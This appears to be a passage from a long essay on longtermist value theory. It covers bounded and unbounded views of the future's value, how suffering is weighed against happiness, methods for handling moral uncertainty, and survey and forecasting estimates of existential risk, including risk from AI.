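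This effect becomes so extreme in very large futures that, even on a view meant to be easygoing, a future must be almost free of bads to be mostly great. Suppose common-sense utopia around a single star gets halfway to the upper limit, and an equal quantity of bads subtracts as much as the goods add. A civilisation then fills all 10²² reachable stars, and one part in 10²² of what it creates is bad. The goods are worth almost 1, but the bads amount to a whole star system's worth and subtract 0.5, which puts the total just below the threshold for a mostly-great future. In proportion, that is like the present world spending about four millionths of a cent of its $400 trillion of wealth on bad things.

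Under joint aggregation the same future scores almost 1, since one part in 10²² hardly changes the sum. This is the easygoing view that Moorhouse and MacAskill were looking for, but it has an odd consequence that they call scale tipping. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel some larger number of galaxies of happiness, so that the future is worth 0, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future mostly great.

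The economist Yew-Kwang Ng's variable-value view avoids scale tipping. It multiplies average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off as the population grows. Adding one happy planet to a million populated galaxies hardly changes average wellbeing, so the value of adding it is near 0. But the view isn't separable, meaning that the value of a change can depend on beings the change doesn't affect. In a universe full of other beings, the view too becomes practically linear unless it counts only humanity's contribution.

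Under all these views, we must also decide whether badness has a limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which the whole solar system supports vast numbers of beings in excruciating pain for very long lives. We can leave it alone or use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly or make this hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times larger is ten times worse, the technology is worth using only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. If badness has a lower limit and this hell is already close to it, a small chance of a painless end is enough to justify using the technology. Forethought finds a lower limit very implausible, since it seems one could always make a hell twice as bad by making it much bigger.

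But without a lower limit, the worst futures are far worse than the best are good, and even a tiny chance of them can make human survival look bad in expectation. Moorhouse and MacAskill think separate aggregation without a meaningful lower limit may be the least implausible bounded view, though it is also among the fussiest.

### Value from variety

*The Saturation View* offers a different reason for a bound. On most views that add up wellbeing, the best use of fixed resources is to copy the single most efficient kind of happy life as often as possible. Many people think a world of varied, excellent lives would be better than a world of identical ones, even if the identical lives were slightly happier on average.

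On the saturation view, each experience adds value to its own type and to closely similar types, and each further copy adds less. If the value of each type follows the curve x/(x + 1), ten units of happiness in one type are worth 0.91, while one unit in each of ten very different types is worth 0.5 per type, or 5 in total. If the range of valuable experiences is limited, so is total value, although the limit may be astronomically high.

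This view isn't separable either, but its failures are milder. Distant civilisations affect what we should do only if they contain a great many experiences that closely resemble the ones we could create. It is not so strange that one more copy of an Egyptian village should be less valuable if a trillion copies already exist.

Forethought considers very bad worlds the strongest argument against the view. If suffering also saturates, then adding an enormous amount of one kind of torture to a world that already contains enough of it is almost harmless. Adding all that torture along with one barely happy life could even be better than adding nothing. If only happiness saturates, a billion galaxies of suffering could be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss that carried an unimaginably small chance of enough barely negative lives. *The Saturation View* leans towards letting suffering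 saturate too, with a very distant lower limit.

### How much better the best uses of resources are

On a linear view, a civilisation that reaches every galaxy may still achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value, depending on what it does there. Suppose the best use of a galaxy is a thousand times better than the use most people would choose. If 1 is the value of putting every galaxy to its best use, a civilisation that puts them all to the ordinary use scores 0.001. If it devotes 1% of its galaxies to the best use instead, it scores about 0.011, and nearly all of that value comes from the 1%.

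*Beyond Existential Risk* calls the underlying claim Extremity of the Best, which says that the most efficient use of resources produces far more value per unit than almost all other likely uses. A more precise version compares the average efficiency of two groups. The first contains the best uses and those at least 90% as efficient. The second contains uses with positive value that fall short of 90% of the efficiency found at the 99.9th percentile. The claim is true if the second group's average is less than a thousandth of the first's. For hedonists, the best use might be whatever computing material produces the most pleasure per joule.

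The claim depends on how people are likely to use resources, and some of them will be trying to do something valuable. It is therefore not enough to argue that almost every possible arrangement of matter has no value, so the best arrangement is vastly better than nearly all others. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors makes working cars. Physics also limits how much computation, and so probably how much experience, a given amount of energy can support.

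Moorhouse and MacAskill think the claim is probably true. They point out that wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers all have fat-tailed distributions, in which a few cases are far larger than the rest. They think the value of experiences follows a similar pattern. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said much the same about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. They suspect both men were exaggerating, but other kinds of minds might be capable of much greater happiness.

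Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, looked for this pattern in a survey. They paid people on the online platform Mechanical Turk to describe their most intense and second most intense pleasures and pains, and to say how many times more intense the first was. After removing 13 likely bots, they had 97 respondents, 77 of whom gave clear enough answers for the main comparison. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. Answers ranged from 1 to 99 for pleasure and 1 to 50 for pain.

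If each step between memorable experiences doubles the intensity, six or seven steps make the strongest about a hundred times as intense as the mildest. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who remembered 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. A heavy-tailed distribution matched the answers better than a bell curve did.

The survey is weak evidence for Extremity of the Best. The sample was small, some respondents may have exaggerated, and several gave ratios that made no mathematical sense. Even a hundredfold range is well short of the thousandfold gap the claim requires. The survey also compared experiences within human lives, whereas the claim concerns value per unit of resources across every kind of mind people might create.

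Research on perception suggests the opposite. Our senses of brightness, loudness and weight roughly follow a logarithmic law, so multiplying the physical stimulus by ten adds a fixed amount to the sensation. For example, a stimulus of 10 might produce 1 unit of sensation, and a stimulus of 1,000 only 3 units. Some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings follow the same rule. If so, concentrating more resources on one intense pleasure would soon add very little pleasure.

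Both findings could be true, because the logarithmic law might hold within each kind of experience while some kinds are far better than others. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, but either could be many times better than eating ice cream. Some people who study pain also use scales on which each point stands for a tenfold increase. Justin Schmidt, who rated insect stings by letting the insects sting him, judged one harvester ant sting equal to ten honeybee stings, and one bullet ant sting equal to ten harvester ant stings.

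People's choices are another source of evidence. *Beyond Existential Risk* asks whether you would prefer ten years as good as the best moments of your life so far, or three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years that are neither good nor bad overall. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days. If you would choose the ten good years, and you care only about the total amount of pleasure, you must think the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best you have had.

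Most people would probably take the ten good years, or at least hesitate, but they may be unable to imagine the alternative. Evolution may also have limited human joy. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes, but nothing can improve them as much in so short a time, so intense pain was more useful than intense pleasure. Designed minds wouldn't have to share that imbalance.

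There is even less basis for an estimate under other theories of wellbeing. Nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. Forethought therefore recommends agnosticism, retreating from Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument a few months earlier that uncertainty itself favours fat tails. For example, a 10% chance that the best uses are 10,000 times better than ordinary ones, and a 90% chance that they are ten times better, gives an average of about 1,000 times better. Forethought replies that this reasoning has no natural stopping point, because even less likely and more extreme possibilities would then dominate the average in turn.

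### How much suffering should count against happiness

Even if we could measure every pleasure and pain exactly, we would still need to decide how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. Southan's *Summary* of work by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen separates this decision from the problem of measurement. Surveys often hide the decision because, as the website Socrethics points out, averaging wellbeing on a linear scale already gives happiness and suffering equal weight.

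Suppose 95% of the experience in some future is happy and 5% is suffering of equal intensity. If suffering has w times the weight of happiness, the value of that future is 95 − 5w. With equal weights, the value is 90. It falls to 75 with a weight of 4, to 45 with a weight of 10, to 0 with a weight of 19 and to −405 with a weight of 100.

MacAskill estimates in draft work that, given moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. He also expects missed opportunities for happiness to be more common than the creation of suffering, and notes that reducing s-risks has proved hard. He therefore suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority, though he is far from certain.

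Suffering-focused authors doubt that any such multiple is right. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) argues that happiness may be no more than the absence of suffering, and that creating happiness is wrong if doing so causes suffering. The beings who suffer are usually not the ones who enjoy the happiness, so it is unclear in what sense the happiness compensates them.

Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* presents what he calls the Astronomical Atrocity Problem. In a vast future, a small minority living in extreme and unrelenting suffering could still number in the trillions, and the problem is whether any amount of happiness for everyone else could outweigh that suffering. In a future of 10²⁴ people, a trillion victims are one person in a trillion, so their suffering barely affects the total even if it is given a weight of 10 or a million. Vinding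 thinks that whether it should count for so little is one of the most important questions about the future, and that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* passes over it.

*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) presents an argument that some suffering is so deep that no amount of wellbeing can make up for it. The argument relies on some structural principles and two main premises. The first is that some populations of terrible lives are worse than any number of lives that are only slightly bad. The second is that adding happy lives, however many and however happy, makes the world worse if enough bad lives are added with them.

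The argument is roughly this. Adding any happy population along with enough slightly bad lives would make things worse overall. By the first premise, replacing those slightly bad lives with the terrible population would make things worse still. So no happy population can make up for the terrible one.

A defender of the total view can reject the first premise and hold that enough pinpricks are worse than any given amount of torture. This position is consistent, but many people find it as hard to accept as Mogensen's conclusion. Forethought describes a similar result for the saturation view. If that view sets the limit on badness further from zero than the limit on goodness, some large and varied population of suffering lives outweighs every possible population of happy ones. Forethought isn't sure whether to count this against the view.

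Suffering-focused views that simply add up everything bad have the opposite difficulty. They imply that a near-perfect paradise could be worse than a small hell if the paradise were so large that its tiny flaws added up to more. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes replies to this objection and to the charge that giving extreme suffering absolute priority ignores scale. Absolute priority avoids the paradise problem, because no number of tiny flaws could matter more than one case of torture. But combined with expected value, it implies that the slightest reduction in the chance of one more case of torture is worth any sacrifice of happiness.

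The most thorough suffering-focused views are minimalist. Vinding explains in *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing* that, on these views, supposed goods such as knowledge and friendship contribute to wellbeing only by reducing bads. A perfect future would then contain nothing bad, and painless extinction would be just as good, unless humanity, by surviving, could prevent suffering elsewhere. The scale from 0 to 1 can't represent such a view, because there may be no future better than extinction.

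### Views that leave some futures unranked

Every view so far assumes completeness, so no two futures are incomparable. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a very substantive assumption.

One reason not to combine happiness and suffering into a single score is that they may be different kinds of value, with no exchange rate between them. Vinding notes that some people regard them as orthogonal, like distances north and east. On this view, one future is definitely better than another if it has more happiness and no more suffering, or less suffering and no less happiness. In other cases there may be no answer. For example, a future with 10 units of happiness and no suffering is better than one with 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and better than one with 5 units of happiness and no suffering, but neither of those two is better than the other.

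We can tell an incomplete ranking from a tie by adding a little happiness to one of the two futures. If they were equally good, this would make that future better than the other. But raising 10 units of happiness to 10.1 doesn't settle whether the happiness justifies 1 unit of suffering, so the two futures aren't equally good either.

A less radical view allows exchange rates but doesn't pick just one. On a linear view, the future with 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering is worth 10 − w, and the future with 5 units of happiness and no suffering is worth 5. The first is better if w is below 5 and worse if it is above 5, so someone who considers every weight from 4 to 10 equally reasonable can't rank them. (MacAskill's range expresses uncertainty about the right weight, which is different from thinking there isn't one.) But a future with 20 units of happiness and 1 of suffering is worth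 at least 10 on every weight in the range, so it is better than both.

We can still calculate expected values on such a view, once for each acceptable weight. Consider a 50% chance of the future with 20 and 1, with extinction otherwise. Its expected value is 8 if the weight is 4, and 5 if the weight is 10. This makes it better than the future with 5 and 0 on every acceptable weight below 10, and equally good at 10. If the chance falls to 40%, its expected value runs from 6.4 down to 4, so it is better on some acceptable weights and worse on others, and the comparison has no answer.

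Rankings can also be incomplete when we have no doubt about how much weight to give suffering. Suppose successive generations have total welfare of 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on forever. The running total is 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, and it keeps swinging between positive and negative by growing amounts. One way of extending addition to infinite sums gives this history an enormous positive value, and another an enormous negative one. If we rank two histories only when all such methods agree, we can't say that this one is worse than an endless history in which every life is happy. *The Saturation View* counts that as a reason to prefer a bounded scale, on which both histories have definite values.

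## Weighing futures when moral theories disagree

Someone who is sure which value scale is right can compare prospects by their expected value. Most people who have read the arguments for linear, bounded and suffering-focused views will be unsure, and may find several scales credible. Expected utility theory, which rests on von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, has no rule for combining these scales.

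An obvious proposal is to treat uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts. For each option, we take its expected value on each moral view, multiply it by our credence (degree of confidence) in that view, and add up the results. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this method in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). In one of their examples, Sophie is certain that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a factual question, or about which experiences make something a person, which is a moral one. It would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat.

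It can make sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths could not have been different. The thousandth digit of pi could not have been different either, but someone who doesn't know it can reasonably pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7.

The difficulty is finding a common unit. Multiplying all of a view's numbers by a thousand leaves its rankings unchanged, so the axioms don't fix the size of its unit. Economists have the same trouble comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Alice's choices show how strongly she prefers coffee to tea relative to her other preferences, but not whether that preference is stronger than Bob's for beer over vodka.

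The choice of unit can matter more than the credences. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives the example of someone torn between the total and average views. If we match the two views on worlds with one person, then in a world of eight billion, raising everyone's welfare by one unit counts eight billion times as much on the total view as on the average view. The total view therefore determines almost every real decision, even for someone who thinks it is probably false. If we match them on worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, the average view determines almost every decision.

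### A safe option and an ambitious one

Moorhouse and MacAskill work through a case with three utilitarian views, each with a credence of one third:

| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded both ways | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The safe option has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future.

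If we use the numbers in the table as they stand, the safe option's expected values are:

- Unbounded: 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.05009
- Bounded both ways: 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77
- Bounded above only: the same, 0.77
- Average: (0.05009 + 0.77 + 0.77) ÷ 3 = 0.53

For the ambitious option they are:

- Unbounded: 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.6
- Bounded both ways: the same, 0.6
- Bounded above only: 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −999.3
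- Average: (0.6 + 0.6 − 999.3) ÷ 3 = −332.7

The safe option does far better than the ambitious one, which comes out far worse than certain extinction. Nearly all of the difference comes from the view on which value has an upper bound but no lower bound. Even if we cut our credence in that view to one in 5,000 and divided the rest equally between the other two, the safe option would still do better.

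But using the table as it stands assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. That is a choice of units, and the views don't require it.

### Other ways of matching the scales

We could instead assume that the gap between the worst and best futures is the same size on every view. We would then divide the numbers by 2 for the unbounded view and the view bounded both ways, and by 10,001 for the view bounded only above. A terrible future then counts about as much on that last view as the whole range of possible futures does on the others, and the ambitious option narrowly wins.

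Forethought also considers matching the values that the views assign to two specified outcomes, such as the actual world and the same world with one more stubbed toe. In this example, the two outcomes can instead be extinction and common-sense utopia. The averages below are comparable only within a row, because each method uses its own unit.

| How we match the views | Safe option | Ambitious option |
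|---|---|---|
| Same gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Same gap from worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Same gap from worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Same gap from extinction to common-sense utopia | 168 | 1,584 |
| Pairwise comparison | 167 | 1,667 |

Pairwise comparison, in the last row, identifies judgements that two views share. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above both count bads in proportion to their quantity, and they rank all choices between bads alike. Moorhouse and MacAskill infer that the worst future is equally bad on both. The two bounded views give the same ranking of all prospects that involve only futures at least as good as extinction, so the best future is plausibly equally good on both.

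Given these judgements, we keep the bounded views' numbers unchanged and multiply the unbounded view's by 10,000. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on the others. The ambitious option scores 6,000 on the unbounded view, which easily offsets its −999.3 on the view bounded above only. It beats the safe option by about ten to one.

This depends on which shared judgements we start from. We could also say that the unbounded view and the view bounded above only should agree about common-sense utopia, a future small enough that the upper limit might hardly matter. We would then multiply the unbounded numbers by 8,000 instead of 10,000. These two multipliers are close, but other pairs of views might appear to agree at several points that lead to very different scales.

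Another method equalises variance, a measure of how widely a view's values spread around their average. We choose a probability distribution over outcomes, called a prior, and rescale the views so that they all have the same variance under that prior. Under Moorhouse and MacAskill's assumptions, the two options then have nearly equal value, but the safe option scores slightly higher.

The prior makes a large difference. Suppose it gives the best and worst futures a 1% chance each and divides the rest equally between common-sense utopia and extinction. The ambitious option then wins by 1.55 to 0.72. If we lower the worst future's chance in the prior to 0.01%, the safe option wins by 0.81 to −0.83. The options are unchanged, including the ambitious one's 10% risk of the worst future. But lowering the worst future's prior probability reduces the variance of the view that is bounded only above,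 so we scale that view's numbers down by less, and its valuation of the ambitious option counts for more.

### When astronomers revise the size of the universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject any method that fixes the difference in value between two of the three outcomes (extinction, the best future and the worst future). This rules out the first three rows of the table. On an unbounded view, how good the best future is and how bad the worst is depend on how much of the universe humanity can reach. From around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought.

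Suppose we have equal credence in an unbounded view and a bounded view, and we set the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future to 1 on each. If a project is worth 0.001 on the unbounded view and −0.0001 on the bounded view, we should go ahead. Then we learn that the reachable universe is a billion times larger than we thought. On the unbounded view, the best future is now a billion times better than we thought, so the project is worth only 10⁻¹² of it. On the bounded view, the best future was already close to the limit, so the project is still worth about −0.0001. Its expected value is now negative, so we should cancel it.

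The project would do exactly as much good as before. It seems absurd that finding more resources should make an unbounded view almost irrelevant to a decision that doesn't involve those resources.

Setting the views to agree on the value of an outcome of fixed size, such as common-sense utopia, avoids this result but can let the linear view dominate. If a linear view and a bounded view give a common-sense utopia around one star the same value, a credence of one in a billion in the linear view lets it decide nearly every choice about settling the other 10²² stars. Forethought warns that some of these methods lead to fanaticism, because ever more extreme views would dominate the average, as with the best uses of resources.

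Moorhouse and MacAskill think variance and pairwise comparison are the most plausible methods. Both make the gap between extinction and the best future larger on the unbounded view than on either bounded view, so the unbounded view should usually carry the most weight in choices between prospects that are all better than extinction. They don't press this conclusion hard, and they note a possible reply. A defender of the unbounded view who did not yet know what the universe was like would want the most influence in possible worlds with far more resources than ours, perhaps infinitely more, and might accept very little influence in our world in exchange.

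### Giving each view an equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue for scaling moral theories' values to have equal variance, because they think fairness requires that theories with equal credence have equal influence over a person's decisions. They object that scaling every theory to have the same gap between its worst and best options gives too much influence to theories that sort nearly all acts into two groups.

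In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian view whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. She can save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. If the two views are scaled so that the gap from worst to best is the same on both, the lie is as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Even at 1% credence, that outweighs saving her family many times over. Equalising variance instead gives the absolutist view less influence, because its acts cluster at the two ends of its scale, which makes its variance large relative to its range.

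However, it isn't obvious that views deserve equal influence. It is hard to see how we could treat a theory unfairly, as we can a person. If little is at stake on some view, we might represent it as a low-stakes view. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether giving views equal influence reveals how they really compare or is only a fair way to put them on one scale.

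The method is also hard to apply. Rescaling separately for each decision would be easier, but it can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. It also treats each decision as equally important to every moral theory, although whether to tell a lie may matter far more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian. Its proponents therefore set the scale once, using the probabilities a person would assign to possible options before seeing any evidence. Astronomical discoveries don't change those probabilities, so this avoids the absurd result about the size of the universe. But hardly anyone could write the probabilities down. The proponents reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not offering a practical procedure.

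Some philosophers think the search for a common scale is hopeless. John Broome, for example, holds that the units of most theories of value can't be compared.

### Choosing without a common scale

The simplest alternative is to act on the most credible view and ignore the rest, but the answer then depends on how we count theories. In the example all three views are tied, so suppose instead that we have 40% credence in the unbounded view and 30% in each bounded view. The unbounded view is the most credible, so we should choose the ambitious option. But if we count the two bounded views as versions of one theory, that theory has 60% credence and we should choose the safe option.

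The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman propose counting two views as one theory only if we are certain they will never give different verdicts in practice. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply with the case of Tracy, who is almost sure that benefits to the worse off matter more but unsure exactly how much more. She has 1% credence in each of 98 versions of this view and 2% in utilitarianism. She would have to follow utilitarianism even when its recommendation is wrong according to all 98 versions.

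Choosing the option that is most likely to be best avoids the counting problem. With the credences above, there is a 60% chance that the safe option is better, however we group the views. But this rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. Suppose Susan has three ways to treat a sick human and a sick chimpanzee. The first is right if the chimpanzee's welfare has no moral value and extremely wrong if it has a lot, and the second is the reverse. The third, sharing the medicine, is slightly wrong either way. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, sharing looks like the sensible choice, even though it has no chance of being best.

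Bargaining takes some account of stakes without requiring a common scale across moral theories. We imagine a negotiator for each view and look for a deal they could all accept. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) considers a version that first gives each negotiator a share of resources in proportion to the person's credence in that view, then lets them bargain. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a similar rule for a donor who might divide her earnings between global health and the long-term future. Dividing resources suits a charity budget better than a single choice that commits all of humanity.

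Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral views as bargainers and apply John Nash's standard solution to bargaining problems. For each view, we calculate how much better a deal is than the disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail. We raise each gain to the power of our credence in the view, multiply the results, and choose the deal with the highest product. Doubling one view's numbers multiplies every product by the same factor, so the units don't affect which deal we choose.

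Suppose the bargain could also be a lottery between the safe and ambitious options, and each view's disagreement point is the option that is worse on that view. If x is the chance of the ambitious option, the gain is proportional to x on the unbounded view and to 1 − x on each bounded view. With equal credences, we maximise x^(1/3) × (1 − x)^(2/3), which gives x = 1/3 and a 3.3% risk of the worst future.

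If we use extinction as the disagreement point instead, Nash's solution is to choose the safe option with certainty. Giving the ambitious option more than about a 0.08% chance would be worse than extinction on the view bounded only above, and giving it a smaller chance loses more on that view than it gains on the unbounded one. In a real negotiation, the disagreement point is usually whatever would happen if talks broke down. Here we have to choose it ourselves, and the decision can depend on our choice.

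The outcome can also depend on how we group decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to helping homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and a common-sense view. On total utilitarianism, killing the one is slightly better, but reducing extinction risk is much better. On the common-sense view, helping the homeless is slightly better, but killing is much worse. If she bargains over each decision separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she bargains over both together, she should let the two die and fund the reduction of extinction risk, which secures what matters most on each view. We can't consider every decision of a lifetime at once, and any smaller grouping looks arbitrary.

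Nash's solution also handles compromise oddly. Many donors who are unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more like to split their money. The solution can favour splitting when value rises in proportion to spending, but it then treats a suitably weighted coin toss to decide which cause gets the whole sum as equally good, and few of those donors would be just as happy with the toss.

In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than at least one version of averaging, though they thought its greater resistance to fanaticism might count in its favour. In the paper published in 2024, they call it an open question which is better.

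## Estimating how likely survival and very good futures are

MacAskill works with two numbers, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that no event this century fixes the future at near-zero value. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a fraction of the value of a best feasible future. Thousands of experts have answered survey questions that bear on Surviving, but the evidence about Flourishing is almost entirely philosophical argument.

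### Forecasts of survival

No survey measures Surviving exactly. Some cover extinction, which leaves out permanent tyranny and irreversible collapse. Others cover disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, and civilisation would probably recover from most of those.

The most elaborate study is now several years old. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions over short periods. For four months they made forecasts, argued about them and could revise them. Nobody can pay a forecaster in 2022 for being right about 2100, so the institute offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say. The institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023)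 and a summary it wrote with Rose Hadshar give these medians:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if both sides weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

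By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and people's accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk, so the experts' smaller error on the Olympiad question does little to support their higher estimates of risk.

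*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey, conducted in 2023, that polled 2,778 AI researchers and covers only AI. Of these researchers, 1,321 gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. That outcome is closer to what Surviving measures than extinction alone is. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on the survey, the group ran it again in 2024, but the page still listed those results as "coming soon".

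The mean answer implies about an 84% chance of avoiding such an outcome, and the median implies 95%. They differ because a minority of respondents gave the outcome a very high probability, which raises the mean. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to have the right probability should use the mean. Otherwise, the choice depends on whether that minority knows something the others don't or is just overconfident.

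The newest expert figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which is based on a panel's answers from May and June 2026. The figures are for a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's probability that AI will cause one is 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. With rapid progress, the median expert's probability of such a catastrophe from any cause is 15%.

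We can't subtract these numbers from 100% to get Surviving. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median for extinction was about a third of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was a ninth. If those ratios still hold, a 15% chance of catastrophe implies a 2% to 5% chance of extinction. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus give a 1% chance of extinction in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, and in a question posted by Tamay (2018), they give a 35% chance that the population will fall by a tenth within five years. At that ratio, a 15% chance of catastrophe would imply a chance of extinction below 0.5%. In all these cases, we would still have to add the risk of existential catastrophes that leave survivors.

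### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the spread reflects who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from the one for AI researchers. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to come and hear about the subject, and they answered more than two years after the researchers. Selection may have affected the 2022 tournament too. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which many people work on extinction risk. About half of the experts also dropped out.

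The wording of a question can change estimates even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an earlier result from the institute. When members of the public gave the risk of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median was 5%. When they filled in the X in "1 in X", after seeing examples of unlikely events, their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but nobody had tested how much less.

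Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the survey of AI researchers because he thought many of its questions assumed that AI poses an existential threat. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, their answers suggest that most are not preoccupied with extinction. But a researcher who worries most about misinformation may still think extinction has a 5% chance.

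Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary much less than people's. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the researchers' question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. This result adds little independent evidence, because the models were probably trained on the published polls.

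MacAskill thinks the chance of survival is above 80%. He cites the tournament, the survey of AI researchers and Metaculus, and offers no argument of his own. The figures above are compatible with anything from about 80% to 99%, and forecasters have no track record on such questions that could narrow the range.

### The case for convergence

Even if few possible futures are mostly great, people may be likely to reach one on purpose. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but engineers set out to build one and succeeded. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines whether future people would aim for the best outcomes.

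Most people with power would have to arrive at the correct moral view, or very near it, and also want what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Many conscientious people don't have this motive. Someone may devote her life to fighting racism because she cares about racism in particular, and carry on even after learning that other work would do more good.

There are several reasons to be optimistic. Prevailing views about slavery, democracy and the position of women have improved over the last few centuries, and if education and wisdom caused this, more progress may follow. Many moral disagreements also turn out to be about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. Advanced AI could settle many factual disputes, point out errors in reasoning and show people what they would conclude after millions of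 years of thought. Altruists may also gain influence by being patient. If they save more than others to help future generations, their share of the world's wealth will grow.

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best track. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough and lets the rest escape. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might eventually achieve 90%, while a worse one would drift towards zero. This would support Dichotomy, the claim that likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best.

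Another argument for convergence relies on how people spend money as they get richer. Suppose a person's preferences have the form

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral aims. Each extra dollar spent on herself adds less to f than the one before, while g rises in a straight line. Economists call such preferences quasilinear.

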